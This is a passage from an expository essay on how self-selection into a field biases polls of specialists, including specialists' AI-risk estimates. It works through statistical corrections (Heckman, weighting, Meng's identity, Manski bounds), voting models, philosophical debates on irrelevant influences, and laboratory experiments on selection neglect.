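| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1.19 |

The shift grows slowly as a field becomes more exclusive. It is only a little over twice as large in a field that takes one person in 10,000 as in one that takes one in ten. A reader who is unsure of the size of the target population can therefore make a rough correction. The correlation matters more, because the shift is proportional to it.

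We can convert these shifts into probabilities by measuring belief in log-odds. Suppose the target population's log-odds for some catastrophe average −2.2, a probability of 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 10% of people enter the field and only belief determines who does, the specialists' average log-odds correspond to 61%. If the correlation is 0.3, they correspond to 20%. A reader who accepts these figures and sees 20% in a poll of specialists can subtract 0.79 from the log-odds to get back to 10%.

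The subtraction requires the population's standard deviation. The specialists' standard deviation is a poor substitute because a filter that raises the average also narrows the range of opinion. If the most convinced 10% enter, their standard deviation is only 0.41 times the population's, so subtracting 1.75 of the specialists' standard deviations would remove less than half of the shift. The filter can therefore produce close agreement among specialists. With a correlation of 0.3, the narrowing is slight, and the specialists' standard deviation is 0.96 times the population's.

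The method also assumes that the entry score and belief follow normal distributions and that entry has a sharp cutoff. If what specialists learned after joining moved all their beliefs by the same amount, the subtraction correctly leaves that change in place. But if later evidence has weakened the opinions they arrived with, part of the shift from selection is already gone, and subtracting all of it overcorrects.

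### Heckman's correction

The 0.3 was an assumption, and a poll of specialists doesn't contain the information needed to check it. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, published in *Econometrica* in 1979), Heckman showed how to estimate the size of the shift from data on people who entered and people who didn't. His main example was women's wages. An economist who wants to know what women in general could earn sees only the wages of women who have jobs, and they took those jobs because the work paid more than their time at home was worth to them.

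Heckman treated the selection effect as a variable that the economist had left out. For research careers, his equation is

average belief of entrants = average belief of everyone like them + b × λ.

Here λ (lambda) is the truncated-normal shift for people with a given chance of entering. It is 1.75 for those with a 10% chance and approaches zero for those almost certain to enter. The coefficient b is the correlation between belief and the entry score, after allowing for recorded characteristics such as age and degree, multiplied by the standard deviation of belief. To make the correction, the researcher first estimates each person's chance of entering from those characteristics, using both entrants and non-entrants, and converts it into λ. The researcher then regresses entrants' beliefs on the relevant characteristics and λ to estimate b and what the average belief would be without the filter.

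This works well only if something affects entry but not belief. Suppose that only age and type of degree predict entry, and that both may also affect belief. λ is then a gently curved function of age and degree, and the regression can separate its effect from theirs only because of the curvature. The shape of the curve follows from assuming a normal distribution, so the estimate would depend on that assumption rather than on evidence.

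For a research field, one plausible candidate is the number of funded positions in the year a student graduated. In a lean year only the keenest graduates get in, while in a good year less convinced ones do too. Suppose 5% of eligible graduates enter in a lean year and rate the field's central claim at 6.2 out of 10 on average, while 20% enter in a good year and rate it at 5.8. The values of λ are 2.06 and 1.40. Dividing the difference in average rating, 0.4, by the difference in λ, 0.66, gives a b of about 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × 1.40 from the good-year average, or 0.6 × 2.06 from the lean-year average, gives an average of about 5.0 for all eligible graduates, including those who never entered.

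The calculation assumes that funding was connected with belief only through its effect on who entered the field. This assumption would fail if donors gave more after an alarming discovery that also changed students' minds. The researcher should also question each group soon after it enters, because otherwise the earlier group will have had longer to learn. A research group at the student's own university would be a worse candidate than funding, because it teaches students the field's arguments as well as making entry easier.

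The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If the true difference between the two groups were 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the good year's 5.8 were right, the estimate for all graduates would rise from 5.0 to 5.4. The method therefore needs large samples or large swings in funding.

A further obstacle is that a survey of only specialists is what Heckman calls a truncated sample. Unlike a censored sample, it doesn't allow a researcher to estimate people's chances of being observed. Correcting it would require records of people who could have joined the field but didn't, such as lists of graduates from the departments that supply the field.

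A plausible filter may not have a large effect. In 1967 data on women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found important selection bias in estimates of how much women worked, but little evidence of it in estimates of their hourly wages.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Another way to correct for a filter is to give more weight to the kinds of people it tends to keep out. Inverse-probability weighting gives each answer a weight of one divided by the person's chance of appearing in the survey. Someone who had a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times, standing in for the nine similar people who are missing.

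In the earlier example, believers were nine times as likely as doubters to join a field, and 95% of its members were believers. If each doubter counts as 1 and each believer as one ninth, then in a group of 100 members the 95 believers have a total weight of about 10.6 and the 5 doubters have a total weight of 5. Believers then make up 68% of the weighted total, which is their share of the target population.

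That calculation used believers' and doubters' chances of joining, which nobody knows for a real field. Survey researchers instead estimate people's chances of answering from what they know about everyone they invited, such as country, age and seniority. Weights based on these estimates correct the result only if, among people alike in those respects, the chance of answering is unrelated to the answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, stress that survey data can't test this assumption, because the answers needed to test it are missing.

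Their example comes from a long-running American survey of young people. In 1991, 78.0% of those who answered had a job. The weights supplied with the survey raise this to 79.6%, which implies that 86.7% of the people who didn't answer had jobs. Other researchers had found that people who left the survey were employed less often than those who stayed, so the weights may well have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. (The survey's designers had intended them for a larger sample.)

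Horowitz and Manski also show that weighting changes nothing if the characteristics used for the weights are unrelated to the answers. They think this may explain why so many researchers report similar results with and without weights. If a survey of specialists gets the same average after weighting by country and seniority, we therefore learn very little about selection on prior belief, because country and seniority may be poor guides to what people believed beforehand. Asking specialists what they thought before they joined the field would be more useful. However, they may misremember, and the researcher would also need to know how common each opinion was among people who didn't join.

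Weighting also doesn't work if the filter admits no doubters, as with the student specialists, because there is nobody whose weight the researcher can raise. If the filter admits very few, the estimate depends heavily on them. A doubter with an estimated 1% chance of appearing in the sample counts as a hundred people, but should count as only fifty if the true chance was 2%.

### Meng's identity

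How much damage can a mild filter do? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula. If a survey invites everyone in a population and some of them answer, then

survey average − true average = r × √((1−f)/f) × s.

Here f is the response rate, s is the standard deviation of the answers that everyone would give, and r is the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and the answer a person would give. The correlation is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to respond. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any population and any filter, as long as respondents give their real opinions.

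If the response rate is 15%, which is realistic for a large survey of AI researchers, and r is 0.05, the square root is 2.38 and the error is 2.38 × 0.05, or about 0.12 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides the population equally, this small correlation means that 16.8% of those who would say yes respond, compared with 13.2% of those who would say no. The survey result is then 56% yes instead of 50%.

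An error of six percentage points may be tolerable, but a larger survey with the same response rate and the same r won't reduce it. Meng measures the loss by asking how large a random sample with full response would be equally accurate. The answer is approximately

f / ((1−f) × r²),

which is about 71 in this case. If the researchers invited 20,000 people and 3,000 answered, their average would be about as accurate as that of 71 people chosen at random. Halving r would raise that number to about 280. Achieving the same gain by getting more people to answer would mean raising the response rate from 15% to 41%, so researchers who can make answering less dependent on opinion may do better than those who chase additional replies.

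Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large survey of voters, he estimated an r of about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump, who were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. With an r that small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. An analyst who ignored the filter would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points instead of about 5. Meng calls this false confidence, which grows with the size of the dataset, the Big Data Paradox.

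Meng could estimate r because the election revealed the true result. He couldn't have estimated it from the survey alone, which contains only people who answered. He suggests using the values from one election as a starting point for the next. Specialists' forecasts about distant events can't be checked this way for many years. Survey researchers can still learn something about r by choosing a small random sample of the people who didn't reply and following up until nearly all of them answer.

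Weighting can reduce r, but Meng shows that unequal weights also increase the factor by which r is multiplied. Weights that fail to reduce r therefore make the error larger.

Meng's formula applies to entering a field as well as to answering a poll. When 10% of people enter and belief has a correlation of 0.3 with their entry score, the correlation between belief and entering is about 0.18, and the formula gives the same shift as the truncated normal distribution, 0.53 standard deviations. A poll of specialists contains both errors, which total about 0.65 standard deviations in this example if believers are more likely both to enter and to answer. If specialists who doubt the field's central claim are keener to answer, the answering error offsets part of the entry error.

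### Worst-case bounds

Readers can calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about the views of people who didn't respond. Suppose 15% of the specialists invited to a survey respond, and 40% of those agree with some statement. Then 6% of everyone invited are known to agree. The true share is between 6%, if none of the people who didn't respond agree, and 91% (6% + 85%), if all of them do. Horowitz and Manski give this calculation in general form, and such limits are often called Manski bounds. The bounds are valid as long as people answer truthfully and the researchers invited the whole population or a random sample of it.

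The gap between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't respond. In 1991, the American survey of young people had data on 5,556 of the 6,812 people in its intended random sample, so the employment rate could have been anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Allowing for sampling error moved each bound by only about one percentage point. Horowitz and Manski conclude that missing answers are usually the larger problem, unless the sample is very small or nearly everyone responds. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had reached the same conclusion in 1954, when they used similar bounds to examine the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour.

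Bounds this wide rarely settle a question, but they can when agreement and response rates are both high. If 60% of specialists respond and 90% of those agree, at least 54% of all specialists agree, whatever the others think. The average of forecast dates has no upper limit, because people who didn't respond could have named any year, however distant. The median has useful limits only if more than half of the people invited respond.

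The bounds are even wider for the target population. If specialists are 10% of the people whose opinion the reader wants, and 15% of them respond, the survey covers 1.5% of that population. If 40% of respondents agree, the true share of the population that agrees could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.1%.

A reader can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strong the filter is. Suppose again that 40% of the specialists who responded agree, and that the reader is confident that neither side was more than twice as likely to respond as the other. The odds of agreement among respondents are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the odds among all specialists must lie between half and double that, which puts the true share between 25% and 57%. If the reader allows a factor of only 1.5, the range is 31% to 50%, which rules out a majority in favour.

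## When specialists joined because they had good information early

Corrections for a filter remove the gap between specialists and the target population as if it were an error, which is a mistake when people joined the field because they knew something. Suppose a few doctors happen to treat the first patients with a new disease, see how serious it is and make it their specialty. They will be far more worried than other doctors, and a reader who subtracts the difference discards the best information available.

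The doctors' observations were an early signal, meaning information bearing on the truth that they had before joining. Other doctors might choose the same specialty because they are anxious by temperament. An outsider usually sees only that both groups joined and are worried.

### Signal plus temperament

Suppose everyone starts at even odds on a claim. Each person's belief, in log-odds, is then the sum of a signal and a temperament, and people enter the field if the sum exceeds some threshold. Signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.5 if the claim is true and −0.5 if it is false, so a signal of 1 adds 1 to the log-odds. Temperaments are also normally distributed, but their mean is zero whether or not the claim is true.

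Let w be the share of the variation in belief that comes from signals, once we fix whether the claim is true. If we set the threshold so that 10% of people enter when the claim is false, the share who enter when it is true depends only on w:

| Variation due to signals (w) | Enter if false | Enter if true | Likelihood ratio of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
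| 25% | 10% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| All | 10% | 39% | 3.9 |

The ratio applies to someone the reader already had in mind, such as an old classmate. The classmate's choice of career is no evidence about the claim if people enter the field only because of temperament, but if they enter only because of good early information, the choice alone should move the reader from 50% to 80%.

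In this model, the same w discounts the classmate's belief, so a belief of x in log-odds is evidence worth w times x. A classmate who is 88% sure has log-odds of 2. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 88% if w is 1, move to 73% if w is a half, and stay at 50% if w is zero.

Nobody can observe w directly, but recruits' accounts of why they joined give some clues. If they can point to something outsiders had not seen, w may be high. If they heard the same public arguments as everyone else and merely reacted more strongly, w is probably low, unless they were also better judges of arguments. That skill counts as signal because it makes their reactions depend on the truth.

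A field can also lower its own w. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* points out that outsiders judge expertise by signs such as citations, confidence and how difficult the work looks. A researcher can improve on these measures by becoming more expert or merely by seeming so. The more careers depend on these measures, the more of the variation among prominent researchers will come from appearances, and the less an outsider will learn from a high reputation.

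### Counting the people who joined

A reader who knows how many people heard the argument for a new field can also learn from how many of them then joined the field. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument, and we expect 40 to join if it is sound and 20 if it isn't. If exactly 40 join, the Poisson formula, the usual approximation for counts of rare events, gives a likelihood ratio of 2⁴⁰ × e⁻²⁰, or about 2,300, in favor of the argument being sound. (The exact binomial figure is about 2,800.) Someone who had given the argument a 1% chance of being sound should now give it about 96%.

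This calculation assumes that the reader knows both rates. Suppose there is one chance in ten that an unsound case would also have attracted 40 people, perhaps because the subject is exciting. The ratio then drops from 2,300 to 10, and a larger audience, like a larger poll, can't raise it any further.

It also assumes that people decided independently. If they came in groups of ten friends who all joined or all stayed out, the 40 recruits represent only four decisions. The ratio is then 2⁴ × e⁻², or about 2.2.

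The size of the audience matters just as much. If 2,000 people had heard the case, 40 recruits would be the number expected from an unsound case, and the evidence would favour unsoundness by a factor of more than 200,000. People in a field know roughly how many joined, but they rarely know how many heard the case and did not join, so a headcount of recruits seldom justifies a factor anywhere near 2,300.

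### Counting one signal twice

The classmate's decision to join the field and their 88% confidence in the claim both come from the same signal. With w at a half, the entry alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.8 and the 88% alone has a ratio of 2.7. The correct ratio for the two together is still 2.7, which takes the reader from 50% to 73%, because in this model anyone with that belief would have entered. Multiplying the two ratios would give 7.7 and wrongly take the reader to 88%.

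The calculation changes if the reader picks a random member of the field instead. This person was certain to be a believer, so we have to divide by the ratio for entry. For a member who is 88% sure, this gives 2.7/2.8, or about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. A member who is 80% sure has a ratio of about 0.7, which is evidence against the claim. The reader can still use the number of people who joined as separate evidence, because the division has removed its influence from the poll.

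Specialists who have worked in the field for years have also seen evidence since joining. Suppose the classmate was 88% sure on joining and is 82% sure now. The log-odds fell from 2 to 1.5, so the later evidence was worth −0.5, and a reader who treats the 82% as new support for the belief updates in the wrong direction. With w at a half, the reader should count half of the original 2 and all of the −0.5, which gives 0.5, or 62%.

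This makes the change in a specialist's belief since joining especially useful, because specialists were selected at entry before the change happened and so could not have been selected for it. Later departures could still have selected for it, if the people whose minds changed most have left.

Readers can also double count evidence they already have. If 40 doctors specialised after reading the same case report that the reader has read, the doctors' choice to specialise shows only that they found the report convincing.

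### How later evidence removes the bias

Suppose the filter leads recruits to misjudge some quantity, such as the year of an event, by b on average. Each recruit then averages this opening estimate with later evidence, giving the evidence k times as much weight. (Here k is no longer the strength of a filter.) The new estimate is

(opening estimate + k × later evidence) / (1 + k).

If the later evidence is unbiased, the remaining bias is b/(1+k). If recruits' estimates start out ten years too early, they are still five years too early when k is 1, two when k is 4 and one when k is 9.

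For a recruit who follows Bayes' rule, k is the precision (one over the variance) of the evidence divided by the precision the recruit attributed to the opening estimate. Confident recruits therefore keep their bias for longer. If they expect their typical opening error to be half as large as other recruits expect theirs to be, their k is a quarter as large for the same evidence. When the others have a k of 4 and are two years out, the confident recruits have a k of 1 and are five years out.

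The more often specialists get feedback, the faster k grows. If each year's results have half the weight of the opening estimate, k reaches 4 after eight years and a fifth of the bias remains. If they have one hundredth of the weight, 93% of the bias remains after eight years.

Forecasts of AI capabilities are more like the first case. Developers release new models often, so specialists who expected too much or too little soon find out. They get no such feedback on their estimates of the probability of human extinction. Another year without a catastrophe is compatible with a wide range of risks, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Entry bias therefore warrants a much smaller discount to specialists' forecasts of near-term capabilities than to their estimates of extinction risk, even when the same people give both. Forecasts of when a much more advanced AI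 will arrive fall in between, because progress towards it provides feedback but the date stays unknown until it arrives. Scored forecasts of AI progress offer a more direct check on how much bias is left.

The formula b/(1+k) is for estimates of a quantity. On a yes-or-no question, evidence adds to a person's log-odds, so two people who start at 50% and 80% stay 1.39 apart in log-odds after seeing the same evidence. The gap between their probabilities does shrink, but it takes a lot of evidence to shrink it much. Evidence worth 6 in log-odds moves them to 99.8% and 99.9%, while evidence worth 0.5 moves them to only 62% and 87%. The evidence on extinction is closer to the second case, so most of the original gap should remain.

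Even frequent feedback may not work as well as the formula implies. People who interpret new evidence as supporting what they already believe, as the supporters and opponents of capital punishment did, give it too little weight or update in the wrong direction. If recruits who change their minds then leave, those who remain will look as convinced as ever. Feedback on one question also doesn't necessarily correct beliefs about another. A specialist could learn to predict capabilities very well and still hold the opinion about danger they started with.

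Later evidence also reduces the advantage of having good information early. Once every hospital has seen the new disease, the doctors who treated the first patients know little that their colleagues don't, apart from what they learned by specialising.

### When the uninformed stay out

Self-selection can also improve a group's judgment by keeping out uninformed people. Economists have studied this in elections, where people often decline to vote even when voting would take no extra effort. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the ballot.

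In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) explain why a sensible person might leave a decision to people with better information. Suppose voters are choosing between the status quo and a reform that is better only if it is cheap. Everyone wants the better option to win. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it is high. If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed person's ballot can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then only by cancelling that voter's correct choice. The uninformed person should therefore abstain, despite being 90% sure that the status quo is better.

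The model also includes partisans, who always vote for their own side whatever the facts. In one example, 36% of the electorate are partisans of one side, 28% are partisans of the other and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom know the facts. Uninformed independents making up 8% of the electorate vote for the side with fewer partisans, which cancels the other side's lead, and the remaining uninformed independents, about 24% of the electorate, abstain. The informed independents, only 3.6% of the electorate, then decide the result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that large elections in this model almost always produce the winner that a fully informed electorate would choose.

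In that model, people know either everything or nothing beyond the shared prior. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) instead gives everyone some information of their own, with each person's chance of being right falling between 50% and 100%. When those chances are spread evenly over that range and the electorate is large, people vote if they have at least a 71% chance of being right, and 59% of them do. No other rule for who votes would make the right result more likely. A ballot shows which option a person favours, and the decision to cast it shows that the person knows a fair amount. Compulsory voting would remove that second piece of information.

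The gain is moderate. With McMurray's numbers, letting the least informed 41% of a large electorate abstain improves the result about as much as making everyone vote and adding 28% more people. The best electorate still includes some people with below-average expertise, because the average citizen has a 75% chance of being right.

These results depend on people recognizing how little they know and abstaining for that reason. McMurray shows that more people vote if each notices other people's overconfidence but not their own. Experiments on voluntary crowds can test whether real people abstain when they should. The models also assume that voters largely share the same goals, and people defer less to voters whose goals differ from their own.

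Strongly opinionated specialists may resemble the partisans in these models, who always turn up, but a survey of specialists also lacks the uninformed independents who work out the size of the partisan lead and cancel it. Voluntary response improves the survey if people answer because they are well informed, but makes it worse if they answer because they are temperamentally sure of themselves. The signal-plus-temperament model therefore applies to answering a survey as well as to choosing a career.

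The reason for abstaining is also different in a survey. In an election between two options, a vote matters only if it changes the winner. *Voting as Communicating* points out that this reasoning doesn't apply when every vote shifts the outcome a little, as every answer does in a poll that reports an average. Abstaining from such a poll can still make sense. If errors are independent and unbiased, an extra answer makes an equally weighted average less accurate when its error variance is more than about twice that of the others. People who are mostly guessing should therefore abstain, but knowing a bit less than the other respondents is not enough reason to do so.

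### Is an accidental origin a reason to doubt a belief?

The question so far has been what outsiders should make of a specialist's belief, but philosophers have mostly asked what believers should make of their own. G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961 and later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard students knew the same arguments but tended to reject the distinction. Cohen found it disturbing that he might hold his view because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the view true.

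Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. In the model above, the irrelevant influence is temperament. An early signal also affects belief, but it is evidence for the belief it causes. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the everyday example of thinking a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies his belief.

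According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant influences are troubling only because they draw attention to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry that clever people at Harvard reject the distinction, but how he came to accept it gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova replies that we can have reason to doubt a belief even when nobody disagrees with it, for example if a dictator had brainwashed everyone.

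Nathan Ballantyne's *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014) extends the worry to critics who never existed. He argues that philosophers who might have worked on a view but didn't can give us reason to doubt it, since they could have found good objections. The difficulty is that someone could always have disagreed with anything, as Vavova says of possible disagreement in general. But the case is much stronger for a field that believers join, since its missing critics are mostly real people who took other jobs, and we know that doubt about the field's central claim kept them out.

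Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that the answer depends on whether the influence might have made people violate their own standards of reasoning. He compares such people to a pilot who has calculated that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that the plane is high enough to risk oxygen deprivation. Oxygen deprivation impairs judgment while leaving the pilot feeling fine, so the pilot should trust the calculation much less, even if it is correct. If Oxford and Harvard taught the same standards, but students at both gave too much weight to the local professors, Cohen is in the pilot's position.

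Suppose instead that the two universities taught different standards and that students applied them perfectly. Elga thinks Cohen would then have no special reason to doubt his belief. Knowing that he could have acquired other standards would be unsettling, but no more so than the general sceptical thought that a perfectly coherent person can still be wrong. Elga's most extreme example is Jill, whose parents tossed a coin and gave her a treatment in infancy that makes arguments for God more persuasive to her. Her twin brother Jack got the opposite treatment. If Jill finds that her belief in God fits all her standards, Elga thinks she may sometimes keep it and consider herself lucky.

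Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, reaches a similar conclusion from permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. After setting aside their reasoning on the disputed question, people might test whether their belief was likely to be rational or whether it was likely to be true. Schoenfield rejects the truth test because it would rule out even beliefs free of irrelevant influences. A perfectly rational hermit who thought about God alone in a cave would fail it if the evidence permitted both answers, because he would have had no reason beforehand to expect to pick the true one. The rationality test is easier to pass. People raised to be religious can pass it if their community gave them one of several reasonable sets of standards.

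Schoenfield is less confident about Cohen. Beliefs formed early in life shape a person's other beliefs and so tend to fit them, whereas a view acquired in graduate school may conflict with standards the student already had. By this reasoning, specialists should be more suspicious of opinions they picked up from colleagues than of the older convictions that led them to the field. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, similarly notes that religious and political beliefs have many causes and many connections to other beliefs, unlike a belief caused by taking a pill. But if one upbringing produced all the connected beliefs, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is true.

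Vavova offers a stricter rule than Elga's or Schoenfield's. People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means not relying on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. In her main example, experimenters use hidden cues to prime half of the participants to find data on pet therapy convincing, then show everyone the data. A participant who is convinced later learns about the priming, but not whether they were primed. The participant can't argue that, because the therapy works, they were lucky enough not to be primed. The experimenter can dismiss the worry of having been primed, because they have no evidence that they were.

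Vavova leaves open how far to revise, but we can calculate this with Bayes' rule once we know the rates. Suppose people who were not primed find the data convincing 80% of the time if the therapy works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, while primed people always find the data convincing. With no risk of priming, being convinced would have a likelihood ratio of 4. With a 50% risk, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A participant who started at even odds should therefore be 60% sure that the therapy works, instead of 80%.

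On Vavova's view, people can keep a belief without first proving their own reliability, because nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once. Specialists need not revise their beliefs merely because they realise that temperament could have drawn them to the field. They should revise them if they learn, for example, that many calmer people with the same evidence looked at the field and stayed out.

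### Insiders and outsiders

This dispute is about when believers may keep what they already believe. Outsiders are deciding whether to adopt someone else's belief, so the presumption in its favour that Elga and Schoenfield defend doesn't help them. They need to know how much more likely the specialist was to hold the belief if it is true than if it is false, which is close to the truth test that Schoenfield rejects for believers. Her objection doesn't apply to outsiders, because they can discount the hermit's conclusion without calling him or her irrational.

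Even if Elga is right that Jill may keep her belief in God, the belief is not evidence that God exists for anyone who knows about the treatment. She would have believed whether or not God exists, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Outsiders can likewise have good reason to ignore a view that specialists reasonably hold.

Specialists have one advantage over outsiders, which is that they know what the early signal was. But they are poorly placed to judge their own temperament, because it affects how strong the arguments seem to them. An outsider who can compare people who joined the field with similar people who didn't may estimate w better than any specialist could by introspection. If specialists saw something important before they joined, they can persuade outsiders better by showing them what it was than by reporting how sure it made them.

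## Experiments on selected testimony and self-selected crowds

To correct for a filter, a reader must notice that some evidence or people are missing. In laboratory experiments, many people fail to notice this even after the experimenter has told them exactly how the filter works.

### Do people correct for a filter they know about?

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule, had to pass a quiz on it and earned more for accurate estimates.

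In one task, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70 and the best estimate was 110. The 74 participants who had to work this out estimated 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one and estimated 110 on average.

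Enke scored each estimate on a scale from 0 (a full correction) to 1 (an average of the visible numbers). Over eight tasks, the first group scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Among the 224 participants in this and two similar versions of the experiment, 51 (23%) mostly answered as if the missing numbers didn't exist, and about a third corrected for them almost perfectly. Many of the rest were inconsistent from one task to the next.

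Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked them directly for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100 or all below it, almost 80% were right. Their difficulty seems to have been remembering that some numbers were missing. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Showing simpler or fewer numbers reduced the score by 0.2 to 0.3, although the missing numbers were no easier to work out. Six earlier rounds with feedback made no difference.

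Another version removed the selection by having the computer choose at random which numbers to show. Participants then only had to count each missing number as 100, the average of all possible values. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see. Neglect of selection may therefore be part of a broader habit of treating the visible sample as the whole.

In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) gave 192 people in a Berlin laboratory a harder problem: deciding whether to invest in projects whose success depended on three ten-sided dice. A project succeeded if the dice totalled at least 22, but each investor saw only one die. In the later rounds, an investment cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile on average only if the visible die showed 9 or 10, which happens 20% of the time.

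Investors also saw how earlier projects had turned out. In one condition, they saw all the projects that two other people had considered, and by the last five rounds they invested 28% of the time. In another, they saw only the projects that the others had funded after looking at a different die. Those projects were better than average because that die was usually high, and investors who saw them invested 36% of the time.

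Two further conditions changed how projects were selected. When a computer that knew all three dice and funded only winners replaced one of the other investors, people invested 42% of the time. Better judgment by those choosing the projects made the visible record more misleading to anyone who took it at face value. When everyone saw the same die, people invested 29% of the time, about as often as with the full record. An investor who saw a 7 then compared the project with others that showed a 7. Earlier investors had chosen on that number alone, so the projects with a 7 that they funded were no better than those they passed over. Readers of a specialist poll could correct for selection in the same way if they knew what it was based on.

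Barron and colleagues then ran a one-round version online with about 1,000 people. Each participant also made the same choices with the probabilities stated, once with the correct probabilities and once with the naive ones, which are what a person who trusted the selected record would believe. In the main group of 202, about 80% invested more than they did with the correct probabilities, and 47% chose exactly as they did with the naive ones. Only 3% chose as they did with the correct probabilities but differently from how they did with the naive ones.

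Probably fewer than 80% of people neglected the filter. That figure includes a quarter of the group, who invested even more than they did with the naive probabilities, and neglect alone doesn't explain that. People also invested too much in this game when they had no past record, so Barron and colleagues lowered the winning total to 17, where people without a record came closer to the right choices. With a selected record, 79% still invested too much, so neglect remains the most likely explanation for most of them.

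Prompts helped less here than in Bonn. Leading questions about the problem made no difference, and neither did a table showing how many projects earlier investors had funded. Using two dice instead of three raised the average only from −0.09 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is naive and 1 is correct. This is probably because Enke's participants could fix their estimate by adding a 70 for each missing number, whereas someone who realises that the dice record is selected must still work out how much to correct for it. Readers of an expert survey must do the same, so a warning that specialists are self-selected may help them little unless it comes with a way to estimate the size of the effect.

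Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent this error either. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that fund companies advertise their better performers, with a median performance rank between the 79th and 100th percentile. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded as if the advertised funds were typical, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In a second experiment, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the error for a large, well-known company. Like Enke, Koehler and Mercer conclude that people ignore where the data came from rather than fundamentally misunderstand selection.

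### Crowds that choose their own questions

Self-selection can also make a group more accurate. Bennett (2020), in *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, reports two experiments conducted with Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers. Online volunteers rated the difficulty of 100 two-choice trivia questions. Some then chose 25 to answer, five from each block of 20, while others got 25 at random. The first experiment had 166 participants, split between an easy and a hard set of questions. The second had 118, used only the easy set and let one group answer as many questions as they liked.

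| Questions and choice allowed | Average person: random / chosen | Majority answer: random / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, choose 25 | 67% / 86% | 73% / 82.5% |
| Hard, choose 25 | 49% / 54% | 46% / 58.5% |
| Easy, choose 25 (second experiment) | 69% / 84% | 78.5% / 76% |
| Easy, choose any number (second experiment) | 69% / 83% | 78.5% / 82% |

Choosing which questions to answer made individuals much more accurate on the easy questions, partly because they picked the easiest ones. When every question counts equally, the gain in the first experiment falls from 19 percentage points to 12. People also used knowledge about themselves. They chose 38% of the questions that they rated easier than other people did, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

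The benefit to the majority answer is less certain. Bennett measures the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. In the first experiment it was only 1.9 for the easy questions and 4.0 for the hard ones, and in the second the data favoured no difference by about seven to one. The evidence for free choice is stronger on a finer measure, the share of correct answers on the average question. That share rose from 69% to 76% when people could answer any number of questions, with a Bayes factor of about 72.

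Letting people choose also has a drawback, because they tend to pick the same questions. In both experiments, seven of the hundred questions went unanswered in the group that had to choose 25 easy ones. This didn't happen when people could answer as many as they wanted, which was 44 on average.

These volunteers chose questions they thought they could answer and skipped the rest, much as uninformed voters abstain. Suppose 100 people face a yes-or-no question: 30 know the answer, and 70 guess and are right half the time. If everyone answers, 65% are right. If 90% of those who know and 20% of those who guess volunteer, 34 of the 41 volunteers are right, or 83%, whichever answer is correct. People who join a field may instead be choosing the answer they already believe.

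Now suppose that people volunteer out of conviction, and that those who favour yes are three times as likely to volunteer as those who favour no. If the answer is yes, about 85% of volunteers are right, slightly more than when people volunteered because they knew. But if the answer is no, 62% of volunteers say yes, so the majority is wrong. A researcher who tested this crowd only on true claims would wrongly conclude that conviction was an excellent way to choose its members.

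Trivia questions allow little of this second kind of selection. One of Bennett's questions was whether North America or Asia is the largest continent, and presumably nobody chose to answer it because of an attachment to either continent. Most people have also often found out whether their answers to factual questions were right. Bennett warns that a self-selected crowd can be less accurate than a random one on questions where the more confident people are more often wrong.

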